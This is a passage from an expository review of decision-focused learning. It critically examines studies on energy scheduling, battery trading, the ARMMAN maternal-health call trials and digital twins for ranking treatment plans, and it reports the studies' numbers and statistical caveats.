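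They then looked at what the simpler decision-focused network had learned on the budget problem. Its predictions for individual customers looked nothing like the true values, but when added up for each advertising channel, they closely matched the true totals (r² = 0.94). The network had learned how much each channel was worth, which is most of what someone dividing a budget needs to know.

### A year of energy scheduling

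Accuracy and cost can also appear almost perfectly correlated. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RL-PaO*, used records from Osaka University to plan a year of electricity use. Each day, a solver uses a forecast of available solar power to decide when to charge the batteries, discharge them and buy power from the grid the next day.

Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different outputs and moves towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the outputs are solar forecasts, and the reward is

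−β × electricity cost − (1 − β) × forecast error,

with both terms scaled to the same range. They tried eleven values of β, from 0 to 1, and nine learning rates, which control the size of each training step.

Across all these settings, the correlation between forecast error and annual cost was 0.973. But Feng and colleagues add that the relationship no longer held for most of the settings with both low errors and low costs. Those are the only settings a planner would consider, so the overall correlation is not enough reason to pick the most accurate model.

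A few bad models are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose three good models have errors of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 12, 11 and 10, so the most accurate one has the highest cost. Adding a badly trained model with an error of 20 and a cost of 30 makes the correlation across all four 0.98. Some learning rates in the study were so small that the program hardly learned anything, which probably had a similar effect. The study's correlation also covers only versions of one method.

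The comparison between methods used 2019 as the test year, after training on 2016 to 2018:

| Method | Annual cost (in units of 10,000) | Cost above perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 963.8 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on cost and error | 1,117.1 | 15.9% |
| Planning over many scenarios | 1,133.9 | 17.7% |
| Planning for the worst case | 1,145.2 | 18.8% |
| SPO+ | 1,207.9 | 25.3% |
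| Forecaster trained on squared error | 1,233.4 | 28.0% |
| Fixed estimate from past data | 1,496.2 | 55.3% |

The forecaster trained on squared error had the lowest prediction error of the baselines, but four other methods led to lower costs. Reinforcement learning led to costs 9.4 percent lower than the squared-error forecaster and 7.5 percent lower than SPO+. The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 12.07 and 9.42 percent, but these are differences between the percentages in the last column.

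SPO+ was at a disadvantage because solar output appears in a constraint here, not in the cost. Planning over many scenarios is the more informative comparison. It uses no decision-focused training, yet it achieved 86 percent of the saving that reinforcement learning made over the squared-error forecaster. The remaining difference was 1.5 percent of the annual cost in a single test year, and it could easily change with the weather. For this problem, most of the benefit came from allowing for uncertainty when making the plan.

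### Trading and scheduling batteries

Smets, Delarue and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Forecasting Electricity Prices with Decision-Focused Learning for Storage Optimization*, which replayed a battery's trades in the Belgian day-ahead market. The battery could charge or discharge at 1 megawatt and store 4 megawatt-hours. A strong neural forecaster, trained for accuracy, predicted the next day's prices, and a second model, tried in fourteen versions, adjusted those forecasts to raise profit.

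Eleven of the fourteen versions improved on the original forecasts. The best cut the decision loss by 17.2 percent and raised the average profit from €2.03 to €2.11 per quarter-hour, about €195 to €203 a day. Perfect foresight would have earned €239 a day. The other three, all trained with SPO+, increased the decision loss by 0.9 to 6.4 percent.

SPO+ did better when training stopped early. Smets and colleagues found that the model fitted the training days too closely when they solved the whole training problem exactly. They switched to a solver that approaches the optimum gradually, checked the decision loss of intermediate models on validation days and kept the best one. This approach applies coupled validation to a decision-focused method, and it produced the best results in the study. Training the best version took 6,075 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for the fastest of the fourteen.

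The design leaves some doubt about where the gain came from. The original forecaster learned from 2022 data, while the second models also learned from January and February 2023, closer to the test days in March and April. A second model trained for accuracy on the same two months might have improved profits too, but the study doesn't include one. There were also only about 30 test days.

In *Decision-Focused Retraining of Forecast Models for Optimization Problems in Smart Energy Systems*, Beichter, Werling and colleagues (2024) compare retraining directly with designed penalties. They replayed records from 199 Australian homes with solar panels, adding a simulated battery to each. A controller forecasts the home's consumption minus its solar output and commits to a schedule for exchanging power with the grid the next day. It then uses the battery to stay as close to the schedule as possible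 and pays heavily for deviations.

The researchers first trained a forecaster for each home with one of eight ordinary losses, including the pinball loss at seven quantile levels. They then trained it further on a mixture of that loss and an estimate of the cost. Neural networks trained on 50 other homes estimated the cost from the forecast, the outcome and the building's characteristics. The same networks were used for all 199 homes, so there was no need to fit a new loss for each one.

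The retraining lowered costs for all eight losses, but by very different amounts. With the pinball loss at the 0.75 quantile, it saved 7.29 percent of what the home would have paid with perfect forecasts. At the 0.90 quantile, it saved over 130 percent of that amount. A poor choice of penalty was therefore very expensive until retraining corrected it, though retraining saved fairly little when the penalty was already well chosen. No simple ratio of prices gives the right quantile, because which forecast errors the battery can absorb depends on how full it is.

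For five of the eight losses, retraining made the planned schedule slightly more expensive. The homes still saved money because they deviated less from the schedule.

### A field trial with 9,000 mothers

Replays like these assume that the recorded outcomes would have been the same whatever the planner did. That is reasonable for a small battery, but not for decisions meant to change how people behave. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly automated voice message with health advice. About 22 percent drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can encourage a mother to keep listening, but the workers can reach only a few hundred mothers each week.

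*Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, describes what they believe was the first field test of decision-focused learning. For each mother, a neural network forecasts four probabilities of listening next week, one for each combination of whether she is listening now and whether she receives a call. The *Whittle index* formula turns these into a priority score. A mother's score is the smallest subsidy that, if paid to the planner for not calling her, would make not calling her as attractive as calling her. Each week, the health workers call the mothers with the highest scores.

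If a call affected only the following week, the score would depend on how much the call changed the chance of listening. Suppose one mother listens with probability 0.90 without a call and 0.92 with one, while for another the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.50. The second should get the call. If the model forecasts 0.60 and 0.62 for the first mother, both forecasts are far too low, but her priority doesn't change. If it forecasts 0.30 both with and without a call for the second, only one forecast is wrong, but she loses the call because its predicted benefit is zero.

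The trial compared two ways of training the same network on records of 19,000 mothers. The two-stage version learned to give high probabilities to the behaviour in the records. The decision-focused version learned to maximize an estimate of how much mothers would have listened if the network had chosen whom to call. An estimate was necessary because the recorded calls followed a different rule, and the records don't show how an uncalled mother would have responded to one.

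The 9,000 participants formed three groups of 3,000. One group received no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks, following the two-stage model in one group and the decision-focused model in the other. The researchers then observed all three groups for four more weeks. A mother counted as engaged in a week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The main outcome was each group's total number of weeks of engagement lost since the start.

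The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement. The decision-focused group lost 560 fewer (31 percent), and the two-stage group lost 181 fewer (10 percent). Each of those two groups received 1,800 calls, so the decision-focused model prevented the loss of about one week for every three calls, and the two-stage model about one for every ten.

Verma and colleagues compared each model's group with the group that received no calls, adjusting for the mothers' characteristics. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect, was 0.024 for the decision-focused model and 0.48 for the two-stage model. Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but this doesn't establish that the two models differ. If outcomes varied about equally within the three groups, the standard error for comparing any two of them, calculated from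 the published figures, is about 0.085 weeks per mother. The models differed by about 0.13 weeks per mother, or 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

They did compare the two models directly on how much mothers' listening changed after a call. In the two weeks after a call, mothers in the decision-focused group listened to each message for an average of 17 seconds longer than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds longer in the two-stage group. This difference was significant, as were the differences on three related measures. However, the models chose different mothers. If one model tended to choose mothers who had just listened unusually little for a week, their listening would have recovered more than the other group's even without a call.

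The forecasts differed much as they had in the advertising benchmark:

| Measure | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, mothers who most merited a call | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of those mothers whom the model also ranked highest | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The decision-focused model was less accurate overall but found almost twice as many of the mothers who would benefit most. The last two rows are rough estimates because the researchers had to infer who those mothers were from a few weeks of behaviour, with at most one call to each.

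### An earlier trial and a second look at the data

Two-stage training had done much better in an earlier ARMMAN trial with 23,003 participants, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021). In one group, health workers called an average of 225 mothers chosen by the Whittle index each week for seven weeks. A second group received the same number of calls in a fixed rotation, and a third received none. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of both trials. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the p-values that treats the losses in the group without calls as exact.

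| Trial | Basis for calls | Reduction in lost engagement | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,003 mothers | Two-stage model | 32% | 0.044 | 1% to 63% |
| 23,003 mothers | Fixed rotation | 5% | 0.74 | −26% to 36% |
| 9,000 mothers | Two-stage model | 10% | 0.48 | −18% to 39% |
| 9,000 mothers | Decision-focused model | 31% | 0.024 | 4% to 59% |

The ranges overlap so much that the two-stage approach may have been about equally effective in both trials. But the trials also used different two-stage models. For the earlier one, Mate and colleagues sorted past participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed from week to week without calls, then used a random forest to assign each new mother to a cluster. All the mothers in a cluster shared the same four probabilities, which let the researchers pool the scarce data on calls. The later model was a neural network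 trained on similarly scarce data without such clusters. The advantage of decision-focused training in the second trial may therefore depend partly on which two-stage model it was compared with.

The statistical tests were open to question because they assume that participants are independent, but whether one mother gets a call depends on how the others in her group rank. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues prove in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities* that comparing whole groups, as the original analysis did, is still valid in large samples when the planner makes all the calls in one round. But the comparison is very noisy because it includes all the mothers who got no call.

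They propose comparing only the mothers who received a call with those in the untreated group whom the same model would have selected. In simulations based on ARMMAN's data, with a fifth of the mothers receiving calls, this cut the margin of error to about a third of its original width. The improvement was smaller for the real trial, where 60 percent of each treated group received a call. The choice of model also matters less with so many calls, because any two models that each select 60 percent of the same group will have at least a third of their selections in common.

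When Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the trial, they still found no significant average effect across all the calls chosen by the two-stage model. The result for the decision-focused model was borderline. Among mothers called in the early weeks, who had the highest priority, the decision-focused calls had a significant effect whether or not the analysis corrected for differences between the groups. The two-stage calls also had a significant effect once the analysis made this correction. These tests again compare each model's calls with no calls. They strengthen the evidence that decision-focused calls work and give some evidence that two-stage calls work too.

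The effects also seem to last. Those established in the reanalysis were up to 50 percent larger when mothers were followed for 25 weeks instead of 10.

ARMMAN's system went on to serve more than 350,000 mothers. According to the 2026 review, a later study with 34,453 participants found that decision-focused calls significantly improved health behaviour, such as taking iron and calcium supplements after birth. The study had no two-stage group, so it supports the calls themselves but doesn't show whether decision-focused training allocates them better than two-stage training.

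### Simulators for comparing plans

The ARMMAN trials used forecasts of how a mother's state changes from one week to the next. A *digital twin* does the same for a more complicated system, such as a patient or a machine. It predicts the next state from the current state and the action taken. Repeating this step can simulate a whole course of treatment, so a doctor could use a twin to compare treatment plans before choosing one. The usual training loss is the error of a single step, averaged over everything the twin predicts.

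Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, give a small example in which this leads to the wrong plan. An action a changes the state by a − a³ on average, but the twin can only learn a change of βa. The training data contain actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. Least squares gives

β = 1 − (average of a⁴)/(average of a²) = 1 − 1.35 = −0.35.

Suppose a higher state is better, and the plans are to hold the action a at −0.58, 0 or 0.58. In reality, these change the state by −0.385, 0 and 0.385 per step, so the third plan is best. The twin predicts changes of 0.20, 0 and −0.20, so it ranks the plans in reverse. Any positive β would rank them correctly but fit the data worse. As with the straight lines through curved costs, the model is misspecified, and none of the plans uses the large actions that dominate the fit.

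Their remedy adds a ranking term to the usual loss. For each pair of plans i and j, let Δ be the true difference in value and Δ̂ the difference that the twin predicts. The ranking loss is

1 − the average over all pairs of tanh(Δ/α) × tanh(Δ̂/α),

where tanh is a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1 and α controls how steep it is. The loss is low when the twin puts the plans in the right order. Pairs of almost equal value hardly count, because Δ is near zero. The true values are usually unknown, so a separate method called *fitted Q-evaluation* estimates them from past records. In the main experiments, the ranking term had a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.9.

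Tests of the method covered six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, and five kinds of neural network. Each twin was used to rank six control policies. Average regret, the value lost by choosing the twin's top-ranked policy, fell 54 percent, from 4.08 to 1.88, while the average squared error of a single step rose 17 percent. These networks were flexible, so the improvement wasn't limited to crude models like the straight line.

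The gain varied widely between tasks. With the best network for each task, ordinary training and the new method had nearly the same regret on the hopping robot (0.59 and 0.60) and on the pendulum (0.08 and 0.03). Most of the gain came from two of the harder tasks. On the four-legged "ant", regret fell from 7.10 to 1.64.

In a simulated cancer case with five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while squared error rose by only 2 percent. Regret also fell from 95.9 to 49.3 on eleven policies that the twin hadn't seen in training. In this case, at least, training for one set of decisions also helped with others that had the same goal.

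Amad and van der Schaar also tried ranking a given list of policies with several simulators that other researchers had designed for learning a new policy. One of these weights each prediction error by how strongly it would affect a policy's estimated value, much as a designed penalty would. Its regret was higher than that of ordinary training on all six tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had to adapt the method from a setting where it can collect new data, and ordinary training had the benefit of the best of five networks on each task.

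Fitted Q-evaluation can also rank the plans without a simulator. It did about as well as the new twins overall, and on the ant it chose the best policy every time. Someone who only needs a ranking could therefore skip the twin. The twin's advantage is that a doctor can check the simulated course of treatment for anything medically impossible and reject it, which can't be done with a single estimated value.
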